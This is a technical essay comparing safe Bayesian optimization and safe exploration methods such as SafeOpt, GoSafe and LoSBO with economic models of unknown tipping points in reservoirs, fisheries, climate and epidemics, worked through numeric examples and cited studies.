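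This agent makes harmful mistakes inside the boundary, and the guarantee holds because the agent has enough rounds to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough horizon can outweigh any single loss. They suggest inescapable traps as a better model of catastrophe. The threshold planner faces such a trap, so it can't rely on this guarantee. It can abstain by staying at the highest safe level but, like Liaw and Plaut's agent, it learns nothing by doing so.

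### Interrupting a failing trial

SafeOpt treats a trial as something that nobody can stop once it has begun. Many robots take time to fail, and a computer can watch them throughout. *GoSafe* uses this time to look for safe regions beyond an unsafe gap. It has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position.
2. Start the robot from other positions as well, to learn which controllers can keep it safe from which states.
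3. Try controllers that have no safety certificate. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a known controller can save it, switch to that controller.

An interrupted controller might have been safe, so the algorithm can try it again once it knows how to rescue the robot from more states. With high probability, no trial ever breaks a safety limit. The algorithm is sure to find the best controller overall only if that controller keeps the robot within the states from which a rescue is possible. It would treat a controller that takes the robot outside those states as a failure every time, even if the path were harmless.

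The researchers tested GoSafe on a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. SafeOpt explored the first safe region in 20 trials. The second stage took another 100, and most trials in the third ended in an interruption. GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that tries to avoid likely failures but doesn't guarantee safety during the search found similar controllers after 28 trials and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials and 7 failures in another. So in this test GoSafe needed about a hundred extra trials to avoid 7 to 10 falls, which is worthwhile only if a fall does serious damage.

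A rescue is possible only if the danger can be detected before it is too late. GoSafe could help the patient whose response falls below the limit at currents between two safe ones, if the physician could switch off the current before it did harm. It would not help with a threshold that gives no warning, or with one whose effects appear years after the crossing.

### Accepting some violations

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, relax the safety requirement itself. Their method has to adjust hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, and SafeOpt could not enlarge its safe set at all in such a test. They require only that each trial be safe with probability at least α. A setting is allowed if

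μ + β · σ ≥ 0,

where μ is the predicted safety margin, σ is its standard deviation, and β depends on α. They call this optimistic safety identification, because a positive β allows settings that will probably turn out to be unsafe.

The rule is optimistic only if α is below one half. For α = 0.3, β can be as high as 0.52, so the rule allows a setting whose predicted margin is about half a standard deviation below the limit. For α = 0.95, β is −1.64, and the predicted margin must be well above the limit, much as in SafeOpt. The rule can reach safe settings beyond an unsafe gap because it doesn't need a chain of certified settings leading to them. Wei and colleagues also bound the expected total shortfall below the limit. For smooth functions this total grows more slowly than the number of trials, but can still grow without bound.

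On artificial problems with 1,000 variables, the method found better settings than five rival methods, and 81 percent of its samples were safe, compared with 77 or 78 percent of theirs. In a month of trials with a paraplegic patient who had an implanted electrode array, it improved control over seven of eight muscles. Three of the 504 trials used settings rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though no pain or injury. That is far fewer than the rule alone would allow, but clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range of settings. Wei and colleagues warn that their method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

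### A single climate or fishery

Nobody seems to have tested these methods on a climate or a fishery, so their assumptions are the best guide to whether they would work there. A laboratory can replace a broken pendulum, but the managers of a unique system make only a few large decisions and cannot start again. Most of these guarantees, however, concern what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit.

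Accepting violations makes sense only if each one does limited harm, as when an overfished stock recovers after some poor years. If the collapse is permanent, a low average rate of violations offers no protection, because the first violation ends the fishery. The managers could still cap the total risk, but in the small example a cap of 5 percent stopped the planner at 0.05.

The managers of a fishery may find a mentor among people who have managed similar stocks, including some that collapsed. The value of their advice depends on local generalization, which here means that stocks that look alike also collapse at similar levels. Managers of several separate stocks can also raise the catch in one and spare the others, which makes their problem more like a drug trial. The climate has no such mentor. Models and evidence from past climates are useful, but they are not a mentor in Plaut and colleagues'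 sense, which is someone who already acts safely in the situation at hand. An adviser who doesn't know where the threshold is can recommend stopping or gambling, and a planner who copies this advice does no better than the adviser.

GoSafe learns its rescues by starting trials from many states. Nobody can do that with an ocean or an atmosphere, so managers would need a rescue they already trusted. Closing a fishery is one, if surveys reveal the decline in time and the stock can still recover. Warming is harder to interrupt because past emissions may push the temperature past a threshold even after the danger becomes visible.

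Abstaining is the most widely available option. Fishery managers can hold the catch at a level the stock has long sustained, but then they never learn how much more it could bear. Even this option is limited for the climate, because the temperature may reach untested levels before the world can hold it steady.

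## How far can the priors and the safety certificates be trusted?

SafeOpt's theorem limits the chance of an unsafe trial to δ, provided that the user has supplied four correct inputs:

- a kernel that suits the unknown function
- an upper bound B on the function's roughness, measured by its norm in the space that the kernel defines
- a limit on the measurement noise
- a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the function's steepest slope

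The probability δ accounts only for unlucky noise and assumes that the inputs are correct. If an engineer is 95 percent sure that all four inputs are right and sets δ at 1 percent, the chance of an unsafe trial could be as high as 6 percent.

One wrong input can make the guarantee worthless from the first round. Suppose the users of the reservoir whose margin is 0.9 − x assume a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 when the true constant is 1. A reading of 0.9 at level 0 then certifies every level up to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, twice the true threshold, so the rule allows the users to let the salt in on their next trial. Even a constant of 0.95 certifies levels up to 0.947, which is still above the threshold of 0.9.

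Cautious users could catch this mistake by trying 0.1 first. The gauge would read 0.8, and a drop of 0.1 over a distance of 0.1 is twice as steep as they had assumed. But although measurements can refute a Lipschitz constant, they can't confirm one, because the margin may fall faster further on.

### Intervals that are too narrow

In the newer valid formulas, β, the number of standard deviations in SafeOpt's intervals, equals B plus a term that depends on the noise, δ and the trials so far, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a β of more than 10. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of uses a heuristic instead, usually a fixed β such as 2, 3 or 4.

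To test whether such shortcuts cause problems in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With β = 2, the true function fell outside the interval at one or more points in 27 percent of cases on average, and the rate varied enormously between functions. This was a hard test because all the measurements came from a quarter of the range that they then checked, but certifying untried settings also means going beyond the data.

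They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The versions with a norm bound used a valid formula for β with δ = 1 percent, so only the bound could be wrong. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety limit that the algorithm achieved.

| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
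| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

On the worst function, SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a norm bound of 2.5, it did so in 1,338. The average failure rate across functions with the norm bound of 2.5 was 0.86 percent, below the permitted 1 percent, but the theorem applies to each function separately. A physician likewise needs the guarantee to hold for the patient being treated, not just on average over a hundred patients.

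Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers who learn by trial and error which β works on their equipment need a tuning phase in which failures are acceptable, whereas SafeOpt is meant for problems where they are not. Setting the norm bound very high doesn't solve the problem either, since more than two thirds of runs with a bound of 20 never started exploring. It is also hard to tell what counts as very high, because none of the known mathematical descriptions of the norm that Fiedler and colleagues reviewed lets an engineer calculate a bound from realistic knowledge of a machine.

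Some engineers now state these conditions openly. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned the six settings of an electric motor's controllers. They cite the criticism and write that their guarantee depends on the kernel, its settings, and the bounds on norm and noise. They also count breaches of hard physical limits separately from breaches of a performance target, and their motor never breached a hard limit.

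### Relying on the slope alone

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It certifies a setting x′ if a reading y at some setting x satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The reservoir's users applied the same rule when they subtracted 0.03 from each noisy reading. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next, but a bad kernel or a β that is too small can now only slow the search down. If L and E are right, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

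Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and they suspect that it would fail to explore properly on some unusual functions. LoSBO also requires a true maximum for the error, which bell-curve noise doesn't have. If E is three standard deviations, there is still a 13 percent chance that at least one of 100 readings will be too high by more than E.

The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can judge a bound on the slope, because physics or a detailed simulation may supply one. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* adds that practitioners have to decide case by case whether such a bound is believable.

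*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering of a real car. The car had to stay within 2 meters of its planned path and could not swing too sharply after a simulated sideways disturbance. It never broke either limit in 15 trials with one steering parameter and 13 with three. Tracking improved by 70 percent with one parameter and 28 percent with three.

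The team was less worried about the kernel. Engineers often refit a kernel's settings as data arrive, and Stenger and colleagues warn that a common method can produce values that contradict what the engineers know, such as extremely low noise. Menn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which refitting during a SafeOpt run led to safety violations. Refitting can't cause violations in LoSBO, because its safety doesn't depend on the kernel.

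The experiment also shows how much the method still depends on judgment. Menn and colleagues chose the car's Lipschitz constants from expert knowledge and simulations. For the swinging limit they used 1.5, half the value in their simulation study. That may well have been right, but 28 trials without a violation are weak evidence for it, because even with a 10 percent risk per trial there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. SafeOpt had no violations in the simulations either, so they don't show that LoSBO was safer on this task. Fiedler and colleagues' tests don't show whether a constant chosen by judgment is safe, because they calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10 percent.

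I'd expect trouble mostly near the limit itself, where many systems change character. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives an example.

Suppose each time step multiplies a robot's distance from its balance point by *a*. If *a* is 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If *a* is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A tiny change in *a* separates the two outcomes, so, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out, functions tend to be least smooth where they become unsafe. The slope that engineers observe in normal operation may be far below the slope there.

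### Estimating the bounds from data

Researchers have recently tried to estimate these inputs instead of guessing them. Tokmak and colleagues' method of simulating measurement errors deals only with the noise, and they still assume that the user knows the norm.

The norm is hard to estimate because a finite set of measurements gives only a lower bound. The function could have a narrow spike between two measurements. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) measure the function on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the simplest curve through the points on each grid. These norms rise towards the true one. For several common kernels, theory describes how the gap shrinks, so the method can extrapolate to the limit.

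The estimates are accurate on test functions. For one sine wave with a true norm of 21.19, the version designed to give an upper bound returned 21.29. But the tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. The method also needs noise-free measurements, a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the freedom to measure anywhere. Wenzel and colleagues use it to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, where running the program on any input does no harm. But to use the method, the reservoir's users would have to take readings beyond the threshold.

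*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimates the norm during the safe search. In each round, its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets aside a few with the largest norms. The bound is then the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low for two.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the simulated functions. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to a prior. The user no longer has to guess a number but has to trust the method used to generate the simulated functions. The 200 test functions came from a similar generator.

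Estimates of the Lipschitz constant face the same difficulty. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a statistical method that repeatedly draws batches of point pairs from existing data and records the steepest slope in each batch. The method then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as the estimate. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) recalculates local constants at every step and leaves a global bound to future work.

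Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating the constant requires measurements that must already be safe. The data therefore come from the region where the function behaves well. In the cliff example, every safe reading is 0.9, so every observed slope is zero, and no statistical method could infer the cliff from these readings. An estimate from safe data is useful only if the function is about as steep outside the measured region as inside it.

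### A different prior for the threshold

The economists' planner needs a prior rather than a bound on the slope, because the stopping rule contains the hazard rate, which comes from the prior. The small example used a uniform prior. Suppose instead that low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with a density of 2(1 − x). The chance that the threshold lies above x is then (1 − x)², and the hazard rate is 2/(1 − x), double the rate under the uniform prior at every level.

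The stopping rule becomes 20 = 38x/(1 − x), so the range of resting points begins at 0.345 instead of 0.513. A planner who starts from 0 and jumps to y can expect

y + 19 · y · (1 − y)²,

which is highest at y = 0.361. Doubling the hazard rate lowers the target by almost a third.

The table shows what happens to planners with each prior when thresholds really follow one distribution or the other.

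| Planner's prior | Target | Ruin and value if the uniform prior is right | Ruin and value if low thresholds are more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.526 | 53%, 5.26 | 78%, 2.77 |
| Low thresholds more likely | 0.361 | 36%, 4.74 | 59%, 3.16 |

A planner who uses the wrong prior loses 10 to 12 percent of the value the right one would have given. The loss is fairly small because gains and risks nearly balance around the best target, so missing it somewhat changes the average little. The chance of ruin is much more sensitive to the prior. A planner who wrongly holds the uniform prior expects a 53 percent chance of ruin but actually faces a 78 percent chance.

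Experience does little to correct the mistake. Someone who gave the two priors even odds, then risked the whole reservoir on a jump to 0.361 and survived, would still put only 61 percent on the uniform prior.

### Planners who distrust their prior

Lemoine and Traeger ask how a planner should act when the prior is itself a guess, a situation that economists call ambiguity. In their model, h is the chance of crossing the threshold before the next period, V₀ is the value of the future without a crossing and V₁ is its value after one. The planner values the future at

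f⁻¹[(1 − h) · f(V₀) + h · f(V₁)].

This is the ordinary expected value if f is a straight line, but the bad outcome gets more weight if f flattens out as values rise. Well-measured risks, such as year-to-year temperature variation, don't pass through f, so a planner whose f flattens out dislikes a gamble on the threshold more than an equally risky gamble with known odds.

In the small example, ruin leaves nothing, so V₁ is zero. If f is the square root, the expression reduces to (1 − h)² · V₀. Squaring the chance of survival doubles the hazard rate, so an ambiguity-averse planner with the uniform prior jumps to 0.361. The neutral planner who thinks low thresholds more likely makes the same jump, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from their behavior.

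The effect is much weaker in the climate model. Lemoine and Traeger raise the parameter that controls aversion from 2, which is neutral, to 100, which they call extreme. With a tipping point of middling strength, this makes the best carbon tax 6 percent higher in 2015. In 2050 it is 12 percent higher if crossing the threshold strengthens warming and 7 percent higher if crossing weakens the removal of carbon dioxide. Crossing the threshold makes the world poorer in this model but doesn't end it, and the effect of aversion grows with the size of the loss.

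Aversion raises the tax in the climate model, though in theory it could lower it. An averse planner will usually pay more to reduce the chance of crossing the threshold, but if a crossing is already likely and costly to prevent, the planner may prefer to save the money for life afterwards. Aversion also changes how much weight the planner gives to the ordinary harm from emissions before and after a crossing, which often pushes the tax down in the model. The motive to prevent a crossing outweighs this effect there because the chance of crossing in any one year is small.

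The choice of prior matters more than the planner's aversion to ambiguity. When Lemoine and Traeger lower the highest possible threshold from 4.27 to 3 degrees, the 2015 tax for the most severe tipping points rises by about 18 percent, from at most $14 per ton to as much as $16.50. The comparison with ambiguity aversion is rough, since the figures for aversion come from milder tipping points. Still, aversion makes the planner more careful without changing the prior, so it can't correct a prior that puts the threshold in the wrong place.

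### A wrong balance and a broken guarantee

With a wrong prior, the economists' planner still weighs risk against gain but strikes the wrong balance, and errors in either direction do similar harm on average. A smoothness bound that is too high slows the algorithm or keeps it from starting. A bound that is too low does more harm, because the stated level of safety is no longer guaranteed and the user may not find out until a trial fails.

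This difference comes more from the objective than from the field. An economic planner who caps risk is just as exposed. With the uniform prior, a 5 percent cap lets the planner go to 0.05. If low thresholds are in fact more likely, the chance of crossing the threshold on the way is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, almost twice the cap.

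## What could each field take from the other?

In the small example, a planner who cannot see the threshold gets 5.26 on average, and one who can see it gets 10.03. The difference comes entirely from knowing the threshold, and safe-exploration researchers have spent years studying how to gather information without crossing a limit. Besides the price that a risk cap implies, economists can offer their work on delayed harm and on rival users who share one threshold, both of which most safe-exploration algorithms leave out.

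### A warning before the threshold

Suppose a geological survey shows, before anyone has pumped, that the threshold lies between 0.8 and 1, with every level in that range equally likely. Levels up to 0.8 then carry no risk, and staying at x forever is worth 20x, so the planner should go at least to 0.8. Just above 0.8, the hazard rate is 1/0.2 = 5, and crossing the threshold would lose 19 × 0.8 = 15.2. Going further would therefore add an expected loss of 5 × 15.2 = 76 per unit, against a gain of 20 per unit. The best target is 0.8, which is worth 16, three times as much as the blind jump.

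Part of that 16 is luck, because a threshold above 0.8 helps any planner, with or without a survey. A planner who had jumped to 0.526 without one would have got 10.5 from the same reservoir. A fair valuation of the survey has to average over every result it might have given. The table assumes that the survey always places the threshold in one of five equal bands.

| Survey result | Best target | Chance of ruin | Value |
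| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.105 | 52.6% | 1.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.205 | 2.6% | 4.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 12 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 0% | 16 |

Even this crude survey raises the average value to 8.21, which closes about three fifths of the gap, and cuts the chance of ruin from 53 to 11 percent. Under the stopping rule, a planner who knows the threshold lies between a and b should stop at a whenever b is less than 1.95 times a. When the threshold is high, a survey can therefore be quite imprecise and still remove all the risk.

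An early warning system can raise the overall chance of crossing a threshold, according to an economic model in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025). In the model, an agency watches a system under stress, such as a fish stock, and calculates a tipping indicator, a number that rises as the system approaches its threshold. The agency sends a warning if the indicator passes a chosen trigger value. The managers learn only whether there is a warning. Because they know one may come, they start more cautiously than they otherwise would. If none comes, they conclude that the threshold is probably still some way off and take larger risks later, which can more than offset their early caution.

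For example, suppose a manager inherits a safe level of 0.6. Without a warning system, the best plan is to stay there, which is worth 12 and carries no risk. Now suppose a single test can detect whether the threshold lies below 0.8. It misses one such threshold in ten and never gives a false alarm. If the test detects no such threshold, the chance that there is one drops from 50 to 9 percent, and a jump to 0.8 becomes worth 14.6, so the manager should jump. Averaged over both results, the test raises the value of the reservoir from 12 to 13.4 and the chance of ruin from zero to 5 percent. The manager is better off by the economists' measure, but anyone who cares only about keeping the salt out would prefer that there were no test.

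According to the University of Augsburg's summary of the work, one trigger value adds the most economic value, another reduces risk the most, and a sensible trigger lies between them. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) write in *Early warning systems* that the best design also depends on how large the damage would be and on the managers' attitude to risk.

Machine-learning methods could improve on the yes-or-no warning. SafeOpt would use the indicator's value, with a confidence interval around it, to estimate how much more the managers could safely increase use. This would work only if the indicator changed smoothly with the level of use and the managers knew the indicator value at which the system tips.

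Both conditions are hard to meet. *Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the model, gives autocorrelation as an example of an indicator. Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. A system close to tipping often recovers slowly from small disturbances, so if 90 percent of a disturbance is left after a year instead of 50 percent, the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But thirty yearly readings can estimate a true value of 0.5 only to within about 0.3, and the fish may be gone before thirty more readings can be collected.

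The indicator can also rise for other reasons. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that a system can lose resilience without having a tipping point, and they want better tests of whether one exists. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, finds that how well the signals work depends on how a system tips. The evidence is strongest for shallow lakes, which mostly lose stability gradually as nutrients build up, and weak for coral reefs, where a sudden shock usually does the damage. Diekert and colleagues wrote in both versions that managers had yet to apply such signals directly. So the idea has been borrowed in theory, but putting it into practice mainly requires a better indicator.

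### Options that inform one another

In the threshold models, surviving at 0.4 does not change the relative odds of a threshold at 0.5 and one at 0.9. Other economists dropped this assumption some time ago, in work that Bardhi and Callander survey under the name of correlated learning. These models treat the unknown relationship between choices and outcomes as a random path, usually a Brownian motion. The path changes by an independent random amount over every stretch, so its height at one point predicts its height nearby better than its height further away. The survey covers applications to search, communication, innovation and competition between firms.

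Brownian motion is a Gaussian process, so these economists and the designers of SafeOpt use the same kind of model. Modeling the reservoir's safety margin this way would overturn the advice to move in a single jump. Suppose the margin is 0.3 at the present level, and its change over a distance d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 · √d. The chance of a negative margin is 2.9 percent at a level 0.1 higher, but less than 0.01 percent at a level 0.025 higher. A step a quarter as long is several hundred times safer, whereas the threshold planner's risk shrinks only in proportion to the step. Someone who moves in small steps can also measure the margin after each one and stop if it has fallen.

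A Brownian path is too jagged to have a Lipschitz constant, so SafeOpt's slope rule could not certify any step as safe. An economist who wanted to certify steps would have to choose a smoother process or accept a small risk at each step.

Callander and Matouschek (2019), in *The Risk of Failure*, use correlated learning to study risk-averse people who learn from the choices and results of those who came before. Low performers decide not to experiment, so they never gain the knowledge that would help them improve, and on average the gap in long-run performance widens. In Diekert's model, by contrast, the user with the low safe level experiments most because they have little to lose.

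Attitudes to risk can explain a difference like this. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of performance, and an experiment adds or subtracts 0.9 with equal probability. The gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 0.28 for someone whose performance is 1, but only 0.02 for someone at 10, so the person at 1 needs a much larger expected gain to justify the experiment.

Economists already have models of correlated options, but none seems to combine them with an irreversible limit and a certified-safe set. Much of the difficulty is mathematical. A planner with a uniform prior over the threshold only has to track the highest level found safe, while a planner who models outcomes as a random path has to keep the whole record of readings.

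### Learning only what matters

GoOSE measures safety only to find out whether the points its optimizer proposes are safe. This fits the economic principle that information has value only if it might change a decision. Economics could add a way to estimate how much each measurement is worth.

Suppose again that the manager is at 0.6 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1, but that extra water is useful only up to 0.7. Knowing the exact threshold would be worth 1.75 on average. A survey that showed only whether 0.7 is safe would be worth 1.5, or 86 percent as much, because there is a three-in-four chance that it is safe, and moving there would then gain 0.1 × 20 = 2. If each survey cost 0.3, the manager should pay for this one but not for a more precise answer, which could add at most 0.25 on average.

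Counting time would change the comparison between algorithms too. Turchetta and colleagues describe a chain of settings in which the measurement at each one is enough to certify the next. With ten settings, the earlier algorithm for moving agents needs nine rounds to certify the whole chain, and GoOSE needs one. If every round took a year, GoOSE would make the last setting available eight years sooner. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a benefit delayed by eight years is worth about a third less. No one seems to have put GoOSE inside an economic planner's problem. The main obstacle is again the need for a gauge, because GoOSE can't direct its exploration toward the goal if safe trials give no information about untried levels.

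### Several controls at once

Most of the economic threshold models have one control, while SafeOpt and GoOSE can handle several. If the reservoir has two wells, the safe limit is a boundary on a plot of the two pumping rates rather than a single number. If pumping 0.5 from the first well and 0.2 from the second has proved safe, so is every combination with less from both. Each new safe trial can add another rectangle of safe combinations, so the edge of the known safe region looks like a staircase.

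Assumptions about the shape of the safe set can show that some untried combinations are safe. Say the users have also safely pumped 0.2 from the first well and 0.5 from the second, and a hydrologist assures them that any mixture of two safe combinations is safe. Then pumping 0.35 from each is safe too. The total is still 0.7, but if each well serves a different village and each village's benefit is the square root of the water it receives, the even split is worth 2.5 percent more. The users gain this without any risk, which is impossible with a single well.

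The calculations quickly get difficult because the prior has to cover every possible boundary instead of every possible point, and the hazard depends on the direction of the next step. Liski and Salanié need three variables to describe a planner with a single stock, and they note that with more than two, economists generally can't assume the best path will settle down. Lemoine and Traeger's climate model is complex in a different way because it has several interacting tipping points. A planner with several controls and an unknown boundary would probably need the approximations that machine-learning researchers already use.

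### The way back

SafeMDP enters a state only after certifying that it has a way back. Economists rarely state such a condition because a planner who works out the value of every future position has already counted the benefit of being able to retreat. Adding a separate constraint could only make that planner's result worse.

The condition is useful when the full calculation is too hard or nobody can say how bad the catastrophe would be. For a stock that keeps growing while its inflow is being cut, the condition determines how early the cuts must start. Suppose the world emits 40 units a year and can lower that rate by at most 2 units each year. Reaching zero takes twenty years and adds about 400 units to the total. If the world knows only that a total of 1,000 units is safe, it must start cutting when the total reaches 600. The amount added during the cuts grows with the square of the starting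 rate, so a world that emits 20 units a year adds only about 100 and can wait until 900.

*Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) treats recovery as an economic choice. Its tipping point has a fixed location, and a resource that has tipped may recover. In the closest earlier model, by William Reed in 1988, recovery was left to chance, and harvesting could neither speed it up nor slow it down. In the 2025 model, recovery is up to the manager, who has to decide whether it is worth the forgone harvest. SafeMDP, by contrast, would rule out tipping the resource in the first place. This stricter rule is more appealing when recovery is uncertain, but it requires a reliable model of how the system changes, which managers of fisheries and climates often lack.

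### When the harm comes late

SafeOpt, StageOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE all assume that a trial shows at once how safe it was. Liski and Salanié model what happens when that information is delayed.

They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. When the first crack appears, the skater has triggered the catastrophe, but it occurs only when the ice breaks. Until then, the skater can head back, and the harm depends on how far the skater is from the shore when the ice breaks. The planner is worse off in one respect, because the planner cannot see the crack.

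In the model, the stock triggers a catastrophe when it first exceeds the threshold. The catastrophe then occurs at a constant rate λ per year, so the average delay is 1/λ years. Let m be the highest level so far and p the probability, judged from the very beginning, of getting this far without a catastrophe. The chance that the threshold lies above m is 1 − F(m). The legacy, the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, is therefore

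π = 1 − (1 − F(m))/p.

With no delay, p equals 1 − F(m) and the legacy is zero. A delay raises p, because some surviving planners have already crossed the threshold.

The legacy rises when the stock sets new records and fades when it doesn't. If the stock is setting records at a rate of q per year and the hazard rate is h, it follows from the formula that the legacy changes at the rate

(1 − π) · (h · q − λ · π).

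Suppose the planner keeps adding a 1 percent risk of crossing the threshold each year, and the average delay between crossing and catastrophe is ten years. The legacy, which is the chance that the threshold has already been crossed but the catastrophe hasn't yet arrived, then settles at 10 percent. At that level, each quiet year removes as much old risk as the planner adds. If the planner stops, the legacy takes about seven and a half years to fall to 5 percent. So if two planners have the same stock and the same record, the one who reached that stock more recently can face a much higher risk.

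#### One condition for two models

Recall that g(x) is the gain from raising the stock by one more unit and holding it there, and D(x) is the loss from a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who raises the stock and then stops for good should stop where

g(x) = λ/(λ + r) · [(1 − π) · h(x) · D(x) + π · D′(x)].

The factor λ/(λ + r) discounts the loss for the delay. It is two thirds if the average delay is ten years and the discount rate is 5 percent. The brackets contain the two older models, weighted by the legacy. With probability 1 − π, nothing has been triggered yet, and one more unit risks the whole loss D. With probability π, the catastrophe has already been triggered, and one more unit only makes it worse, by D′, the rate at which the loss grows with the stock.

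In the carbon budget example, the threshold lay somewhere below 1,000 units and a catastrophe would cause a loss equivalent to 800. Without a delay before the loss, the planner stopped at 200. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5 percent, a planner who somehow knew that nothing had been triggered would stop at 467, only because the loss is further off.

A real planner has a legacy, and its size depends on how fast the planner emits. In this example D′ is zero, so a higher legacy always favors emitting more. If emissions are capped at 10 units a year, the best plan starting from zero is to emit at that rate for 57 years and stop at about 566 units, with a legacy of 19 percent. If the cap is 40 units a year, the best plan is never to stop. The condition is met at about 814 units, but by then the catastrophe has probably already been triggered, and stopping there is worth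 968 units, compared with 991 for never stopping.

#### Fatalism and retreat

This is an extreme case of Liski and Salanié's first theorem. Let E again be the level where a planner with no legacy would stop, and let M be the level to aim for if the catastrophe is certain to come. The theorem applies when E is below M, which happens when a higher stock does little to worsen the catastrophe. A planner who starts below E then never reduces the stock, which rises to some level between E and M and stays there. The higher the legacy at the stopping point, the higher the final level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. The planner has little reason to hold back if the catastrophe is probably coming and restraint would do little to soften it.

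The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which M is below E because the harm depends heavily on how high the stock is when the catastrophe strikes. A high legacy makes the planner cut back at first. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy fades and the planner has less reason to hold back, so the stock rises again and ends at E, or at the old record if that was higher. The theorem requires this final level to be below both N and the highest possible threshold. The legacy affects how far the stock falls and how long it stays down, but not its final level.

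Suppose each unit of carbon in the air at the moment of catastrophe adds harm worth 3 units of emissions, or 2 after discounting for the delay. A planner who is already above E and sure that the catastrophe is coming would give up 1 unit of emissions to avoid 2 units of harm. With a legacy of π, the expected harm is 2π, so the planner should remove carbon if the legacy is above 50 percent and hold steady if it is below. After removing carbon, the planner returns to the old level and stays there.

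If the old record was below E, the planner goes past it and starts to take new risks. So with a delay, experimentation can stop and later resume, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the last step was safe. This never happens in the model without delay, where a planner who has stopped learns nothing by waiting.

Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. In the first, the planner puts more weight on the economy. Infections start at 32 and stabilize between 50 and 110, ending higher when the initial legacy is higher. In the second, the planner puts more weight on lives, and infections start at 230. A complete lockdown is best if there is any legacy, and it lasts longer when the legacy is high. Infections later return to 230 in every run.

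They also suggest that the model might explain why Sweden's Covid-19 policy was lenient while Finland's and Norway's were strict. On this account, Swedish officials thought the catastrophe was already on its way. I'm not convinced, because a high legacy leads to leniency only under the first theorem. Under the second, it leads to a stricter lockdown, so the explanation holds only if officials in all three countries also believed that reducing infections would do little to limit the damage from the catastrophe.

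Diekert studied delay in 2017 and found that a single experiment is still best. The two results are compatible because, in Diekert's model, ruin leaves nothing regardless of the level of use. A user who may have crossed the threshold therefore has no reason to retreat, and without a retreat there is nothing to resume.

#### Acting in the dark

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) independently develops a similar model. Crossing an unseen tipping point raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a constant, which is equivalent to the same delay between crossing and catastrophe. But the stock in this model affects the decision maker only through the risk, and it never falls, so the decision maker can't retreat and chooses only how fast to increase it.

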